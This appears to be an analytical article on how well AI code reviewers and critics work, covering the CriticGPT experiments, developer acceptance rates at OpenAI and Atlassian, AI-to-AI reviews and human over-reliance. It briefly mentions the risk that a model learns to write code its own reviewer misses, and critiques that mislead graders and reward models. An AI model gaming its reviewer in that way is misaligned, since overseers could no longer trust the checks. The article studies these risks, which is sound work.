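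Even a critic that finds most of the bugs may not help much with this task, because it also comments on the correct solution. Suppose it reports the real bug in 60% of the failing solutions and invents a serious bug in 40% of the passing ones, independently. There are three possibilities for each pair:

| Which solution the critic reports a serious bug in | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the failing one | 36% |
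| Only the passing one | 16% |
| Both or neither | 48% |

Suppose a contractor is right 65% of the time without help. If they follow the critic whenever it reports a bug in only one solution and use their own judgement otherwise, they are right in 36% + 0.65 × 48%, or about 67%, of pairs. Detecting such a small improvement with separate sets of pairs would take more than 7,000 judgements with critiques and as many without, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

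If the contractor could recognise and ignore half of the invented bugs, their accuracy would rise to about 77%. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how well people can check what the critic writes. The 20-minute limit and the ban on running code made checking harder than it is for most programmers at work.

The result is also about an early model, so it is weak evidence about current reviewers that run code and search whole projects. The design is still useful because it measures the final judgement against a known answer. McAleese and colleagues expected it to become more informative as critics improved.

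### Answers that a first rater called flawless

CriticGPT also reviewed many answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had already called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code, although CriticGPT had trained on code reviews. When CriticGPT reported a problem, McAleese and colleagues asked a contractor to review the answer and the critique together. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

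The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general, so comparing them doesn't show that the critiques made raters four times as likely to notice a serious problem. Suppose a second rater would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers without any help. If CriticGPT flags 250 of the 1,000 and these include all 60, a rater who never saw a critique would mark down 60 of the 250, or 24%.

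In that case, CriticGPT would be useful for choosing which answers to check again, but its explanations would have made no difference. If it had flagged 250 answers at random, a second rater would have marked down only about 15 of them without help, and the critiques would account for the other 45. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the two percentages are not enough to determine where.

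The critique may also have swayed the contractors. Someone who reads a specific, confident complaint may lower the rating even if the problem is trivial or invented. The contractors also answered a slightly different question from the second raters, since they judged whether the critique had found a serious problem instead of rating the answer afresh. They accepted hundreds of reported errors in "flawless" data, which McAleese and colleagues describe as errors found, but some of those reports may have been wrong.

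A better experiment would randomly assign answers to these four groups:

| What the second rater sees | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| A flagged answer with no critique | Measures how often people notice the problem by themselves |
| A flagged answer with CriticGPT's critique | Measures how much the critique changes their rating |
| A flagged answer with a plausible but false critique | Measures how easily a critique can mislead them |
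| An unflagged answer with no critique | Measures whether CriticGPT picks out worse answers |

The raters without critiques should not know which answers CriticGPT flagged. Experts with more time and better tools would decide whether each answer had a serious flaw, without knowing how the raters had judged it. The evaluator could then compare how often raters with and without critiques marked down flawed answers, and how often they marked down sound ones.

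Misleading critiques could be especially harmful in training, because if a critic repeatedly persuades graders of the same false claim, a reward model can learn their mistake. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new biases of this kind while removing old ones. They thought the ideal test would be to compare models trained with and without the critic's help, but this was too expensive.

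### What developers do with the comments

Nobody has a list of correct answers for code written at work, so companies often measure whether developers act on a reviewer's comments. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The figure was 46% for comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% for comments on changes written by people. More than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive.

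A code change made in response to a comment shows that the author thought the comment was worth acting on. It does not prove that the comment was right, that the author would have missed the problem without it, or that the new code is better. If authors act on 53 of 100 comments, they may have fixed 50 real problems and 3 invented ones, or 30 real and 23 invented. The rate would be 100% if authors followed every suggestion, including the wrong ones. At OpenAI, code authors often made the changes with help from Codex, so acting on a doubtful comment could be easier than investigating it.

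Nor does the lack of a change prove that a comment was wrong, since the author may have put off the fix.

The gap between 46% and 53% is just as hard to interpret. The reviewer may be wrong more often about code written by Codex. People may also be more likely to discard a change by Codex instead of repairing it, or may care less about its details. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, but acknowledge that the two sets of changes may differ. These rates cover only the problems the reviewer reported. In their separate test on known problems, the reviewer missed a larger share of those in Codex's code.

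The software company Atlassian compared its AI code reviewer, RovoDev, with human reviewers. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) counts a comment as resolved if the developer changes the relevant lines in the next version and the issue goes away. In one week of July 2025, developers resolved 38.7% of RovoDev's comments and 44.5% of human reviewers' comments.

RovoDev had an advantage in this comparison because, before it posts a comment, a filter predicts whether the comment will lead to a change. The researchers trained this filter on more than 50,000 earlier comments, labelled by whether the code's authors had resolved them, so it selects comments likely to score well on the measure they use to evaluate the tool. Such a filter could favour an easy suggestion about readability over a warning about a serious flaw that would take weeks to fix. Human reviewers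 also ask questions and discuss design, which may be valuable even when it doesn't change the line they comment on.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also report that pull requests with RovoDev comments were completed faster, taking a median of 14.35 hours from creation to completion, compared with 20.73 hours for those without. They had fewer human comments too, with an average of 2.87 compared with 4.45. But the RovoDev comments were not assigned at random, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of changes.

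To check whether the result came only from differences between pull requests, the researchers looked at weekly figures from a year before the tool's wide release to 24 weeks after it. Completion times and human comments both fell significantly, which makes that explanation less likely. But there was no comparison group, so anything else that changed at Atlassian around the same time could have contributed. An earlier industry study, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), found that pull requests took longer to close with an AI reviewer, though most practitioners in the study saw a minor improvement in code quality.

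A fall in human comments may mean that RovoDev dealt with simple problems so that people didn't have to, or that people looked less carefully because a tool had already reviewed the code.

Measuring developers' replies instead of their changes leaves out the comments that get no reply. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, on public GitHub projects. Among comments that received a reply, developers accepted 36.4%, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest with colleagues. But only 31,073 of 332,693 comments (9%) received any reply. The overall acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3% to 94%, depending on how many of the unanswered comments developers accepted.

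Developers also reject valid suggestions. Lin and colleagues attribute 43.3% of rejections to false alarms. In another 42.0%, the suggestion was valid but the developer had chosen a different approach or preferred another style. GPT-5.1 assigned most of these labels from the developers' replies, so they reflect what developers believed about the comments, not an independent check of the code.

### When AI writes the code as well

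More pull requests are now both written and reviewed by AI. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified about 2.8 million pull requests written by AI agents between January 2024 and April 2026. At least 248,641 of them (8.8%) received an AI review. In 208,145 cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code.

A reviewer might be too lenient with code from its own product, or might miss errors it would also have made. The comment counts don't show obvious leniency. Of the four products with enough data, Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q wrote 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on their own code than on other products' code, and OpenAI Codex wrote about the same number on both. However, a few pull requests with many comments produced most of the difference, and the code itself may have differed.

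More comments would not rule out shared blind spots. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not measure whether comments were correct or how many bugs the reviewers missed. They propose inserting known bugs into pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model or an unrelated one. The records also do not show whether a person reviewed the code, so the 8.8% is not the share of AI-written changes that no person reviewed.

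The question matters at OpenAI because the same underlying model writes and reviews code. In a talk, Trębacz warned that the model might learn to write code in ways its own reviewer does not catch.

### Over-reliance

People rely too much on a critic when they accept its comments without adequate checking, or when they stop looking for errors that it has not reported. The best direct evidence of the narrowing of attention comes from an experiment with 29 programmers. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and collected 72 reviews, divided equally among three conditions:

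- Reviewers worked without help.
- Reviewers started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4.
- Reviewers started from a review that correctly listed every planted problem. The researchers told them that an AI had written it.

Reviewers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT reported. Those given a review, whether ChatGPT's or a perfect one, mostly commented on places it had already marked, while those without one commented on a much wider variety of places. ChatGPT's review increased the number of minor problems that reviewers reported, but not the number of serious ones. Even the perfect review saved no time, because reviewers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Neither kind of review made reviewers more confident.

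The experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate improvement in finding serious problems. GPT-4 is also much weaker than current AI reviewers. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues still cited the experiment as a reason not to trust AI reviews too readily. A better critic would find more serious problems, but it would not necessarily stop people from checking only the passages it flags.

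A simple calculation shows what this narrowing can cost. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, a person working alone finds 50, and the person and the critic find bugs independently:

| Bugs the critic reports | Person keeps searching everywhere | Person checks only the critic's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 found | 40 found |
| 70 | 85 found | 70 found |

This assumes that the person confirms every real bug the critic reports. A person who stops searching finds fewer bugs with the weaker critic than they would alone. With the stronger critic, they find more than they would alone, but still miss 15 that they would have caught if they had kept searching. A study that compared only people with and without the stronger critic would show the improvement but not the 15 missed bugs.

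In deployment, a review with no comments can create the same problem. Trębacz said that people at OpenAI had begun to rely on the reviewer to verify code, and might assume that code it approved was safe to release. OpenAI monitors how often problems get past the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, which would be better evidence of a benefit than the number of comments that led to changes. But they give no figures, and better code-writing models could have had the same effect.

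Survey evidence suggests that AI review alone does not relieve overloaded reviewers. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses. Developers reported that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. Some also worried about relying on it too much. The survey can't show that AI review failed to help, because the busiest teams may have been the most likely to adopt it.

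Of the developers who answered a question about how their reviewing had changed, 71% said they now concentrated more on design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This may be a good use of their time if the AI reviewer catches low-level bugs reliably, but otherwise there may be nobody looking for the ones it misses. A company could test this by planting harmless bugs that its AI reviewer is known to miss, then comparing how often people catch them after the AI reports no problems with how often they catch them without an AI review.
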